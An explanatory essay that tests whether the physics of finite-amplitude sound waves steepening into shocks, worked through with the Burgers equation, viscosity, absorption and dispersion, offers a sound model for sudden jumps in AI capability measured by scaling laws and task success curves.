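# Wave Steepening as a Model of Sudden AI Capability Jumps

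## Smooth scaling, capability jumps and what the comparison has to supply

Wave steepening is a process in fluid physics in which the high-pressure parts of a loud sound wave travel faster than the low-pressure parts and gain on them, until a gentle slope becomes a shock, a very thin moving layer across which the pressure changes almost discontinuously. AI progress looks similar because its inputs grow fairly steadily while its results sometimes seem to arrive all at once. The comparison can explain sudden jumps only if a similar mechanism produces them.

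No established forecasting literature is based on this comparison. Forecasters mostly fit curves to past results and extend them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for instance, fits several candidate curves to past data and checks how well each one predicts held-out data. Waves do appear in the literature as a metaphor. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two shapes that automation might take, but doesn't use a wave equation for either.

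### Training, loss and compute

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

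Success is measured by the *loss*, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that was certain of every right token would have a loss of zero, but text is not that predictable. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI developers to adopt the measure as a common standard.

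*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network and about four in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. For N parameters and D tokens, the usual approximation of compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND.

Loss falls with compute along a curve so regular that a short formula fits it. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law, and in its one-input form it reads

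$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from finished training runs. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) quotes a recent example from Microsoft AI, the fitted law L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 (C/10²²)^(−0.177).

| Compute (operations) | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.124 | 0.428 |
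| 10²³ | 0.981 | 0.285 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.885 | 0.189 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.822 | 0.126 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, so halving that loss takes roughly 50 times the compute. The curve has no threshold and no stretch where progress suddenly speeds up. It is only a fit, however, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

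The two-input form separates the size of the model from the amount of data. Its best-known version is four years old. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant 1.69 estimates the unpredictability of the text itself. The middle term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the last is the penalty for limited training data. The formula shows how a developer could use a lot of compute inefficiently. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, has a size penalty of only 0.05 but a data penalty of 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size,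 on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, and it did beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but developers do not always follow it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that Meta trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. The one-input law does not cover such choices, because researchers fit it only to the best result at each level of compute.

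Developers use these laws to avoid expensive mistakes. They train a series of small models of increasing size, fit a curve to the results, and predict how well a large model should do before paying to train it. Bu and colleagues at Meta used runs of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout its training, with an error below 0.5%. They also forecast the loss of a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters. For this they used Microsoft's published law for final loss and fitted the shape of the training curve to the smaller models and to 3 of the large model's 95 recorded checkpoints. The forecast extrapolated about 130-fold in compute from the smaller models and came within 0.3% of the final loss. Loss therefore changes smoothly both as models get bigger and from step to step within a training run.

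### What counts as a capability jump

People care whether a language model can translate a contract or prove a theorem, but the loss curve does not show where such abilities begin. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's essay, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. (OpenAI measured these on its own evaluation data, so they are not comparable with the Microsoft figures above.) No one could have guessed from these numbers alone that the ability to do research mathematics would appear between 0.91 and 0.76. Researchers have disputed since 2022 how many such sudden appearances are real and how many come from the way tests are scored.

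A *capability jump*, then, is a large change in what AI can do over a small change in a stated input. The input must be stated because the same rise can look sudden against one input and gradual against another. Suppose that models of one family pass 10% of a test at 10²⁴ operations and 90% at 10²⁵, with a smooth curve in between. On a logarithmic compute axis, the whole rise fits into a single tenfold step, which looks steep if the axis covers ten of them. On a linear compute axis, it takes up nine-tenths of the distance from zero to 10²⁵ and looks gradual. Against the calendar, it depends on spending. A developer who takes three years to raise compute tenfold sees steady improvement, while one who does it in six months sees something close to a leap. If the developer releases only one model at each end of the range, customers see the score go from 10% to 90% in a single release, however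 smooth the underlying curve. Inside a single training run, the axis is the number of training steps, and an ability that forms within a small fraction of them has jumped on that axis even if no pair of releases ever shows it.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's own figures to plot the loss of the company's models against their release dates. The fitted line falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A developer who began to raise compute faster would produce this bend even if loss kept following the same scaling law. Better training methods would also produce it, by lowering the loss reached with a given amount of compute. The release dates alone cannot separate the two explanations.

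Progress can also speed up without a jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on this index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The rate more than doubled, but the faster gains still followed a straight line.

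The comparison also has to specify what the vertical axis measures, because loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared openly released reasoning models with the same underlying loss and found that their index scores still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov says it is uncertain whether the same holds for the leading closed models. But if the result is even roughly right, a smooth loss curve does not guarantee smooth progress in ability. Progress from reinforcement learning can still be steady. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*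 (2026) describes a method whose gains stayed in a straight line against a logarithmic axis over long runs.

### The argument from waves

Put as an argument, the comparison runs as follows.

1. Waves that start out smooth can form shocks.
2. They do so because the speed of each part of the wave depends on its local height.
3. AI progress has a counterpart of height, position, time and speed.
4. So smooth inputs can yield sudden jumps in AI capability.

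The claims about waves are beyond dispute for the right kind of wave, so premise 3 is the one to test. Read strictly, it requires the four AI quantities to be related to each other in the same way as the four wave quantities, with the counterpart of height setting the counterpart of speed. Naming four AI quantities after the wave quantities is easy, but the conclusion doesn't follow from that alone.

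The profile of a steepening wave moves, and its parts move at different speeds. The comparison therefore needs a profile of AI ability that also moves. A scaling law does not provide one, because it is a fixed curve that developers move along as they spend more.

The most natural candidate for the wave's profile is the success curve, which plots the probability that a model completes a task against the time the task takes a human, on a logarithmic scale. Success rate corresponds to the wave's height and task length to position. As models improve, the curve shifts towards longer tasks. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so that four doublings of task length separate the two points. If both points advance by one doubling every four months, the curve keeps its shape. If the 80% point instead advances one doubling every three months and the 20% point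 one every six, the curve steepens, because the gap shrinks by two doublings a year. The two points would be two doublings apart after one year and would meet after two, if both rates held.

A success curve could also have been steep from the start. It would then pass any given task quickly, and workers who do that task would see AI go from hopeless to reliable in a short time, even though no part of the curve had moved faster than any other. Sudden change is therefore weak evidence for wave steepening, because a curve that was always steep would also produce it, and so would a long gap between releases.

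Another candidate is that AI systems now help to build their successors, which might make the speed of progress depend on the level it has reached. This resembles a steepening wave, where speed depends on height, but "level" here means the overall ability of the best systems, a single number that changes over time. Steepening requires a range of heights at the same time, spread along some axis, so that the higher parts can catch up with the lower ones.

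### Judging an analogy

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse assesses such comparisons in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) by dividing an analogy into three parts. The *positive analogy* consists of the properties that the two things are known to share, the *negative analogy* of those on which they are known to differ, and the *neutral analogy* of those not yet known to be either. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* repeats, compares gas molecules with billiard balls. Both have mass, but only the balls have colours. Any property of the balls that physicists have not yet checked in the gas is neutral. The neutral properties make the comparison useful because physicists can use them to decide what to check next.

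Checking a model's neutral properties can show either that its subject shares them or that it doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Its early success with hydrogen showed that it shared something real with its subject, but when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the neutral properties turned out to be negative, meaning that those atoms did not share them.

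Hesse also set out analogies in a table with one column for each of the two things compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains that similarities run horizontally, between the columns, while relations within each thing, such as cause and effect, run vertically. An earlier analogy from sound shows why the vertical relations matter. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light at particular frequencies much as tuning forks give off notes, so they searched the spectra for the patterns of a harmonic oscillator. Atoms and tuning forks do both emit at particular frequencies, so the horizontal similarity was real, but atoms do so for a different reason, which physicists found only with quantum theory.

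If success curves are the chosen counterpart, the positive part of the analogy between wave steepening and AI includes a profile that varies gradually along an axis and moves over time. The negative part includes the medium. In air, each layer of gas pushes on the next, but a one-hour task exerts no force on a two-hour task, so pressure between neighbours does not move the success curve. The comparison could still hold, because different systems can obey the same equation, as a pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit do. Hesse called such a match a *formal analogy*. To claim one here, a forecaster would need measured speeds at several heights of the curve and a rule relating speed to height that holds from year to year. Whether AI progress has such a rule is unknown at the outset, so the question belongs to the neutral part.

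## How a finite-amplitude wave steepens into a shock

For sound in air, physicists can derive the rule relating speed to height from the properties of the gas. The height of the wave at any point can be either the extra pressure there or the velocity *u* of the air, because the two rise and fall together in a wave travelling in one direction. Even in a very loud tone, the air moves back and forth at only a few metres per second, while the sound travels through it at about 345. A wave has *finite amplitude* when it is strong enough for its effect on the air to noticeably change how the wave travels.

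### Why crests outrun troughs

At the crest of the wave, where the air is compressed, the air moves forward in the direction of the sound. It carries the sound along, which adds *u* to the sound's speed. Compression also warms the air, and sound travels faster in warm gas. In an ideal gas the warming adds a further (γ − 1)u/2, where γ is the ratio of the gas's specific heats at constant pressure and at constant volume. Air has a γ of 1.4, so the warming adds 0.2u. In the trough the air moves backward and is cooler than average, so both effects slow the sound down. The local speed is therefore

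$$c = c_0 + \beta u, \qquad \beta = \frac{\gamma + 1}{2} \approx 1.2$$

where c₀ is the speed of a very weak sound. Garrett (2020), in *Nonlinear Acoustics*, derives this formula and notes that in gases the motion of the air matters more than the warming.

A 1,000-hertz tone with a peak pressure of 1 kilopascal, or 1% of atmospheric pressure, has a level of about 151 decibels. At its crest, the air moves forward at 2.5 metres per second and is about 0.8 °C warmer than average. The crest travels at about 348 metres per second and the trough at about 342.

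Linear acoustics, the standard theory of everyday sound, leaves out this difference. It assumes that a wave does not alter the medium it passes through and drops every term that multiplies one small wave quantity by another. Over a short distance the error is tiny, since the crest gains only 3 millimetres on the middle of the wave for every 345 millimetres travelled. But the crest gains another 3 millimetres with each further wavelength, so the error grows with distance.

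The value of β depends on the material. In water it is about 3.5, mostly because compressed water is stiffer. It can also be zero or negative, and then the front of the wave does not steepen. Garrett describes heat waves in superfluid helium that keep their shape at 1.884 kelvin, because the two effects on speed cancel at that temperature. In helium films less than about three atoms thick, the troughs travel faster than the crests, so the wave leans backward.

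### From speed to slope

A wave whose parts travel at c₀ + βu obeys the equation u_t + (c₀ + βu)u_x = 0. Here u_t is the rate at which the height changes over time at a fixed place, and u_x is the slope, the rate at which it changes with distance at a fixed time. Two changes make the equation simpler. An observer who moves along at speed c₀ sees only the differences in speed, and choosing new units for the height absorbs the factor β. What remains is the inviscid Burgers equation ("inviscid" means that it has no viscosity term):

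$$u_t + u\,u_x = 0$$

In this equation the height at each point is also the speed at which that height travels. To see why, follow a point that moves at speed dx/dt = u. The height at the moving point changes at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = u_t + u_x\frac{dx}{dt} = u_t + u\,u_x = 0$$

so it does not change at all. If the height is constant, so is the speed, and the path is a straight line in space and time. Such a path is a *characteristic*. A point that starts at x₀ with height u₀(x₀) is at

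$$x = x_0 + u_0(x_0)\,t$$

at time t. To find the later shape of the wave, one slides every point of the original profile sideways at its own speed. No point moves up or down, so the wave gets no taller.

The slope does change. Consider two neighbouring points a small distance d apart, on a part of the profile with slope q₀. Their heights differ by q₀d, and so do their speeds. After a time t the distance between them is d(1 + q₀t), but the difference in height is still q₀d. The new slope is the height difference divided by the distance:

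$$q = \frac{q_0}{1 + q_0 t}$$

Calculus gives the same result. Differentiating the Burgers equation with respect to x gives q_t + u q_x + q² = 0. The first two terms together are the rate of change of the slope along a characteristic, so

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -q^2$$

Dividing by q² shows that 1/q increases by exactly one for each unit of time, and the formula for q follows.

Where the height rises in the direction of travel, the slope is positive. The parts in front are faster, the points spread out, and the profile flattens. Where the height falls in the direction of travel, the slope is negative and the faster parts are behind. There the slope grows, and the steeper it is the faster it grows. It becomes infinite when 1 + q₀t reaches zero, which happens first on the characteristic that starts at the steepest downward slope. The breaking time is therefore

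$$t_b = -\frac{1}{\min u_0'(x)}$$

where u₀′ is the slope of the initial profile and the minimum is its most negative value. A profile with no downward slope never breaks. For any other profile, the time of breaking follows from the initial shape alone, before any steepening has taken place.

### A sine wave that breaks at t = 1

For the initial profile u₀ = sin x, the slope is cos x, which is most negative at x = π, where it equals −1. The breaking time is therefore 1. The height at x = π is zero, so that point stays fixed while the crest approaches from the left and the trough from the right.

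| Time | Slope at x = π | Slope at x = 0 | Position of the crest | Height of the crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.57 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.67 | 2.07 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −4 | 0.57 | 2.32 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −10 | 0.53 | 2.47 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −100 | 0.50 | 2.56 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 | 2.57 | 1 |

The steepest slope takes half the time to breaking to double, and most of its growth comes at the very end. Someone who watched only the slope would get little warning. The slope's reciprocal gives much more warning because it approaches zero at a constant rate, passing through −1, −0.5, −0.25, −0.1 and −0.01. Two accurate measurements of the reciprocal are enough to predict the breaking time, provided the wave obeys the equation.

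At t = 1 the crest is still well short of x = π. The slope has become infinite at a single point, but the height does not yet jump there and has stayed between −1 and 1.

Steepening makes an existing difference in height more abrupt, whereas in some other equations the height itself grows without limit. Derevianko, Bungartz and Dietrich (2026), in *Rational neural networks for tracking complex singularities of nonlinear PDEs*, computed an example of each. Their Burgers wave starts as −sin x, which is the wave in the table shifted by half a wavelength, and it forms a shock at t = 1. Their solution to a nonlinear heat equation, u_t = u_xx + u², starts as cos x and grows without limit as t approaches 3.174. In some models of AI research that speeds itself up, capability also goes to infinity, which steepening doesn't predict.

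The mathematics also works for waves whose speed is some other function of height, c(u). The speed then obeys the Burgers equation, c_t + c c_x = 0, so the breaking time depends on how quickly the speed falls along the profile. In principle, this allows the formula to be applied to a success curve. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the curve moves towards longer tasks, so its high parts are behind its low parts, as steepening requires. In the earlier example, the 80% and 20% points would meet after two years. Some neighbouring levels between them must meet at least as soon, so the curve would become vertical somewhere within two years. This holds only if each level's speed stays constant.

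### How far a sound travels before it breaks

For a pure tone, the breaking time translates into a distance. If the air at the crest moves at speed U, the acoustic Mach number is ε = U/c₀. With k = 2π/λ, where λ is the wavelength, the steepest downward slope of the initial wave is −kU. Multiplying by β turns this into a slope of speeds, so the wave breaks after a time 1/(βkU). It covers c₀ metres in each second of that time, which gives the *shock formation distance*

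$$D = \frac{1}{\beta \varepsilon k} = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\beta\varepsilon}$$

For the 1-kilopascal tone, ε is the peak pressure divided by γ times the atmospheric pressure, or 1,000/(1.4 × 100,000) = 0.00714. The wavelength is 0.345 metres, so k is 18.2 per metre and D = 1/(1.2 × 0.00714 × 18.2) ≈ 6.4 metres. The speeds of the crest and the middle of the wave give the same distance. The crest moves about 3 metres per second faster than the middle, and the wave breaks when the crest has gained 1/k, or about 55 millimetres. That takes 18.6 milliseconds, in which the sound travels 6.4 metres.

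Because D is inversely proportional to the pressure, quiet sounds have to travel enormous distances. These are the figures for a 1,000-hertz tone in air with no absorption, in a wave that doesn't spread out:

| Sound level | Peak pressure | Shock formation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 decibels, roughly conversation | 0.028 pascals | 226 kilometres |
| 120 decibels | 28 pascals | 226 metres |
| 151 decibels | 1,000 pascals | 6.4 metres |

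(Garrett prints 460 metres for the 120-decibel tone, but the formula in the same chapter gives half that.)

The distance of 226 kilometres is purely theoretical. According to Garrett, absorption in dry air reduces a 2,000-hertz tone to about 37% of its amplitude over some 7 kilometres, and this kind of absorption is proportional to the square of the frequency, so the corresponding distance at 1,000 hertz is about 28 kilometres. The conversational tone would therefore fall to less than a thousandth of its initial amplitude before it could break, and the difference in speed between crest and trough would shrink as it weakened. Real speech also spreads out in all directions, so it weakens much sooner and never forms a shock, even though its crests travel slightly faster than its troughs.

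An engineer with a microphone can measure steepening long before a shock forms. A pure tone starts with a single frequency and gains overtones at two, three and more times that frequency as it distorts. The second harmonic, at twice the original frequency, grows in proportion to the distance the wave has traveled. Garrett calculates that by the time the wave reaches the shock formation distance, the original frequency has lost 12% of its amplitude because energy has moved into the overtones.

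Engineers also need to predict where a wave will break. In *Analysis and prediction of shock formation in acoustic energy transfer systems*, Meesala, Hajj and Shahab (2020) studied devices that transmit power wirelessly with sound, in which distortion and shocks waste energy. They calculated the shock formation distance from the motion of the vibrating disk that produces the sound, and checked the method against a detailed simulation and earlier measurements.

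Physicists use the same reasoning when the medium varies from place to place. *Nonlinear steepening of a fast magnetoacoustic wave* (2026) applies an inviscid Burgers equation with a varying coefficient to a magnetic wave in the Sun's outer atmosphere, and locates the shock by calculating where characteristics first cross. *Nonlinear acoustics and shock dynamics in isentropic atmospheres* (2023) derives a critical steepness below which a wave never forms a shock, because it reaches the end of the atmosphere first.

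### After the wave breaks

If the points of the sine wave keep sliding after t = 1, the profile folds over. At t = 2, three characteristics arrive at x = π together, with heights of about 0.95, 0 and −0.95. A water wave can do something like this because its surface can curl over and fall, but, as Acoustics Today (2019) points out, a sound wave can't have three different pressures at one point.

Physicists therefore replace the fold with a vertical jump, the shock. They position it using the fact that the Burgers equation conserves the total amount of u, which is the area under the profile. Sliding the points sideways leaves this area unchanged even after the profile folds. The jump has to preserve it too, so it must cut off equal areas on the two sides of the fold, a condition called the *equal-area rule*.

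Conservation also determines the speed of the shock. Write u_L for the height just behind it and u_R for the height just ahead. In one unit of time a shock with speed s advances a distance s, and over that distance the height changes from u_R to u_L. The total amount of u therefore rises by s(u_L − u_R). That amount has to come from the flow. Under the Burgers equation, u flows past any fixed point at a rate of u²/2, so the net inflow is (u_L² − u_R²)/2. Setting the two equal gives

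$$s = \frac{u_L + u_R}{2}$$

The shock moves at the mean of the speeds on its two sides. It is slower than the part of the wave behind it and faster than the part ahead, so it absorbs both.

In the sine wave, the heights on the two sides of the shock are equal and opposite, so the shock stays at x = π. The jump grows from zero at t = 1 to its maximum of 2 at t = π/2, when the crest and the trough reach the shock. Only lower crests and shallower troughs arrive after that, so the jump shrinks to 1.90 at t = 2 and 0.57 at t = 10. It is never larger than the difference between the original crest and trough. A loud tone likewise becomes a sawtooth wave that loses height as it travels, because friction and heat conduction inside the shocks dissipate its energy. Garrett's formula implies that a 1,000-hertz sawtooth with a peak of 1 kilopascal loses half its height in about 20 metres.

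The speed of the shock depends on what is conserved. Before breaking, a smooth Burgers wave conserves the totals of both u and u². After breaking, it can conserve only one of them. If it conserves u, a shock that drops from height 1 to height 0 moves at a speed of 1/2. If it conserves u², the speed is 2/3. The rule that makes the wave steepen doesn't determine which is conserved, so physicists use the conservation laws of the real system. It is hard to say what a success curve would conserve, so a forecaster could at best use the comparison to predict when the curve becomes vertical, not how the front would move afterwards.

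Even conservation leaves some problems with more than one solution. Suppose the wave starts as a step up, with height 0 on the left and height 1 on the right. A jump that moves at speed 1/2 would conserve u. So would a ramp that gets steadily wider, because its front moves at speed 1 and its back doesn't move at all. The *entropy condition* rules out the jump. It allows a shock only where characteristics run into it from both sides, which for the Burgers equation means

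$$u_L > s > u_R$$

The step up fails this test because characteristics would have to come out of the jump carrying heights that no part of the initial wave had set. The test's name comes from gas physics. A gas gains entropy when it passes through a compression shock, and for a weak shock the gain is proportional to the cube of the pressure jump. A shock that expanded the gas would lower its entropy, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Solving the equation with a small viscosity and then reducing the viscosity to zero selects the same solution as the test.

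Characteristics end at a shock, and the information they carry is lost there. Many different initial profiles can produce the same shock, so an observer cannot tell from its present shape how gentle the original slope was or when the wave broke. The observer needs measurements from before the front was steep to show that it formed by steepening.

### How physicists came to accept shocks

Siméon-Denis Poisson published an exact solution for finite-amplitude sound waves in 1808. Coulouvrat, in *Sonic boom more than two centuries of investigation*, notes that the solution assumed a constant temperature and that Lagrange had found a similar expression in the 1780s. Poisson's solution implied that waves distort and break, but according to *Early history of nonlinear acoustics*, no one recognised this for 40 years.

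*The Curious Events Leading to the Theory of Shock Waves* (Salas, 2006) describes how the Cambridge astronomer James Challis noticed in 1848 that Poisson's solution could put the maximum velocity and zero velocity at the same point. This happens when the crest reaches the middle of the wave, at t = π/2 for the sine wave above. George Stokes replied in the next issue of the same journal that the solution fails earlier. He derived the slope formula q₀/(1 + q₀t) and obtained the breaking time as the reciprocal of the steepest downward slope. He suggested that a "surface of discontinuity" then forms, but he expected internal friction to prevent a true discontinuity.

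In *On the Mathematical Theory of Sound* (1860), Samuel Earnshaw analyzed a piston pushing air along a tube. Denser parts of the wave gain on the front until a "bore" forms there. Ignoring changes of temperature, Earnshaw found that each part of the wave is overtaken by the part behind it after a time equal to the speed of sound divided by the piston's acceleration when it produced that part, so the faster the piston accelerates at the start, the sooner the bore forms. Earnshaw also expected loud sounds to travel faster than quiet ones, so that a distant listener might hear a gun before the order to fire it. Bernhard Riemann published a similar theory of "compression shocks" the same year, showing that a shock must move faster than sound in the air ahead of it and slower than sound in the air behind it, which is the gas version of the inequality above.

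Stokes had balanced mass and momentum across the jump, but William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and Lord Rayleigh both objected that energy did not balance. Stokes gave in and cut the discussion of the discontinuity from an 1883 collected edition of his work. William Rankine had already shown in 1870 that the gas inside a shock must exchange heat between its particles, so the smooth gas laws that Stokes and Rayleigh had used do not apply there. Pierre-Henri Hugoniot, in work published after his death in 1887, derived the energy relation across the jump and the rise in entropy that follows from it. The dispute did not change the formula for the breaking time, apart from a correction for the warming of the air.

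Salas blames the delay partly on a poor understanding of thermodynamics and partly on the lack of a proper mathematical theory of discontinuous solutions. Rayleigh estimated in 1910 that a shock in ordinary air is about 30 nanometres thick, but still maintained that shocks could not exist without viscosity or heat conduction. Horace Lamb's *Hydrodynamics*, a standard British textbook, repeated the objection about energy as late as its 1932 edition.

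## When waves do not steepen

The inviscid Burgers equation describes a frictionless wave described by a single quantity. Real waves lose energy, and many involve several quantities or travel at speeds that depend on more than the local height. Any of these differences can weaken, stop or reverse steepening, even when speed depends on height.

### Viscosity and the thickness of a front

Friction and heat conduction smooth out differences between neighbouring parts of a wave. The *viscous Burgers equation* represents this with one extra term:

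$$u_t + u\,u_x = \nu\,u_{xx}$$

The constant ν sets the strength of the smoothing, and u_xx is the curvature of the profile. The curvature is negative at a crest and positive in a trough, so the new term lowers crests and raises troughs. It acts most strongly where the profile bends sharply, such as at the top and bottom of a steepening front. The slope never becomes infinite, however small ν is.

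A front between two constant heights, u_L behind and u_R ahead, instead settles into a shape in which smoothing exactly offsets steepening. In a front that moves at a constant speed s without changing shape, the equation reduces to

$$\nu\frac{du}{dx} = -\tfrac12\,(u_L - u)(u - u_R)$$

where s is the mean of the two heights, as for a shock without viscosity. Writing Δ for the jump u_L − u_R, the solution is

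$$u = \frac{u_L + u_R}{2} - \frac{\Delta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\,(x - st)}{4\nu}\right)$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the front is S-shaped. The middle 80% of the drop spans about 8.8ν/Δ. Halving the viscosity or doubling the jump halves this thickness. In air, a shock formed by the 1-kilopascal tone from the previous section would be a few hundredths of a millimetre thick.

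G. I. Taylor worked out this balance for weak shocks in gases in 1910. Crighton (2006), in *The Taylor internal structure of weak shock waves*, warns that other effects can upset it, including the wave's spreading and absorption by the walls of a tube.

Every level of the steady front moves at the same speed, although the higher levels would move faster without the smoothing. Measured speeds alone would therefore not show that the front tends to steepen. Similarly, if the slope of an AI success curve stays constant over the years, the curve may have no tendency to steepen, or something else may offset that tendency.

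### Steepening against absorption

Whether a shock can form depends on whether the wave breaks before absorption has weakened it too much. The *Gol'dberg number* compares the distances over which the two happen:

$$G = \frac{\ell}{D}$$

D is the shock formation distance, and ℓ is the distance over which absorption alone would reduce the wave to about 37% of its amplitude. Adding viscosity ν to the sine wave that breaks at t = 1 gives G = 1/ν. The wave's steepest slope starts at −1 and at first changes at the rate −1 + ν, where −1 comes from steepening and ν from smoothing. The front therefore begins to steepen if G is above 1 and to flatten if G is below 1.

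*Nonlinear Acoustics* works through the case of a 2,000-hertz tone with a peak pressure of 900 pascals in a tube 10 centimetres wide. The shock formation distance is 3.6 metres and the absorption length is 20.6 metres, so G is 5.7 and a shock forms. In open air, with its absorption length of about 7 kilometres, G is about 2,000. (The chapter prints 200, but its own distances give ten times that.)

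The kind of absorption matters as well as the amount. A wave in open air weak enough to have a G of 5.7 would distort noticeably but never become a full sawtooth, because a sharp front needs overtones and open air absorbs them much more strongly than the original tone. Open air absorbs the second harmonic four times as strongly as the original tone, while the tube walls absorb it only about 1.4 times as strongly.

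If absorption instead reduces every height at the same proportional rate a, the threshold is exact. The slope along a characteristic then obeys

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -q^2 - aq$$

If a downward slope is steeper than *a*, it grows until it becomes infinite, while a gentler one fades away. Simulations in *Diffusive approximation of a time-fractional Burger's equation in nonlinear acoustics* (2016) suggest that shocks also form only under certain conditions when the damping depends on the wave's past, although numerical smearing makes it hard to tell a true shock from a steep but smooth front.

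A strong link between height and speed is not enough to produce a shock. Liquids full of tiny gas bubbles, which doctors use to improve ultrasound images, can have a β of about 200, compared with 1.2 for air. But *Acoustic Nonlinearity Parameter B/A in the Suspension of Ultrasound Contrast Agents* (2018) finds a Gol'dberg number below 1 for a typical example, because the bubbles absorb 5 decibels per centimetre. A high Gol'dberg number is not enough either if the wave has not travelled far. Acoustics Today (2005) advises engineers to compare the distance travelled with the shock formation distance first, since distortion has no time to build up over a much shorter distance. A forecaster would likewise need to know how long parts of a success curve had been moving at different speeds.

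### How a shock loses height

In the viscous Burgers equation, a steady front dissipates energy at the rate Δ³/12, where Δ is the size of the jump across the front, whatever the viscosity. Lowering the viscosity makes the front thinner and steeper, and the steeper slope exactly offsets the effects of the lower viscosity and thinner front on dissipation.

For a sawtooth wave of wavelength λ and peak height U, this loss leads to

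$$\frac{1}{U} = \frac{1}{U_0} + \frac{2t}{\lambda}$$

where U₀ is the height at the start. The height falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, unlike ordinary absorption, which removes the same percentage over each metre. As the jump shrinks the shock also gets thicker, and eventually ordinary absorption takes over and the wave becomes smooth again.

A single step down between two constant heights keeps its full height indefinitely, because no lower crests or shallower troughs reach it and the flow from behind replaces the energy it loses. A success curve that runs from nearly 100% on short tasks to nearly 0% on long ones is more like that step. If it formed a shock, the equation would not make the shock fade.

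### Dispersion breaks the front into pulses

In many media, short waves travel at a different speed from long ones, an effect called *dispersion*. A steep front contains many short waves, so dispersion can pull it apart. The standard example is the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which applies to long waves in shallow water, among other things:

$$u_t + u\,u_x + \delta^2 u_{xxx} = 0$$

The last term makes short ripples travel more slowly than long ones, and the constant δ sets its strength. It does not dissipate energy.

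Zabusky and Kruskal (1965), in *Interaction of "Solitons" in a Collisionless Plasma*, solved this equation on a computer. Their wave started as cos πx with δ = 0.022, which made the dispersion term at most 0.4% of the size of the steepening term. At first the front steepened just as the inviscid Burgers equation predicts. Near the breaking time, ripples appeared behind it, and by 3.6 times the breaking time they had grown into a row of eight separate pulses, each of which kept its shape as it moved. Zabusky and Kruskal called these pulses *solitons*.

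A soliton's speed increases in proportion to its height, so taller solitons catch up with shorter ones. They pass through each other and come out almost unchanged, so no shock forms. Solitons can also be taller than the original wave. The width of the tallest one implies a height of about 2.8 above its surroundings, while the original wave measured 2 from trough to crest. After about 30 breaking times, the solitons came together and nearly rebuilt the starting shape, which would have been lost in a shock.

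Physicists later produced all eight solitons in a water tank, according to the University at Buffalo's *Study solves 50-year-old puzzle tied to enigmatic, lone wolf waves* (2016), although water waves lose some energy over long distances. When both viscosity and dispersion act on a wave, its front changes from a train of ripples to an ordinary viscous shock as viscosity becomes stronger relative to dispersion (*Dispersive shock waves and modulation theory*, 2016).

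According to Whitham's *Linear and Nonlinear Waves* (1974), most kinds of wave motion are dispersive. In such waves, a point's speed depends on both its height and the shape of the profile around it, so the breaking-time formula can predict when the front will get steep but not what happens next.

### When the faster part is in front

A step up spreads into a widening ramp, which physicists call an *expansion wave*, or a fan, because its characteristics spread out from one point. For a step from 0 to 1, the ramp has the shape u = x/t between x = 0 and x = t. The steepness of the original profile soon becomes hard to tell from the fan, since initial slopes of 1 and 10 fall to 0.091 and 0.099 by t = 10.

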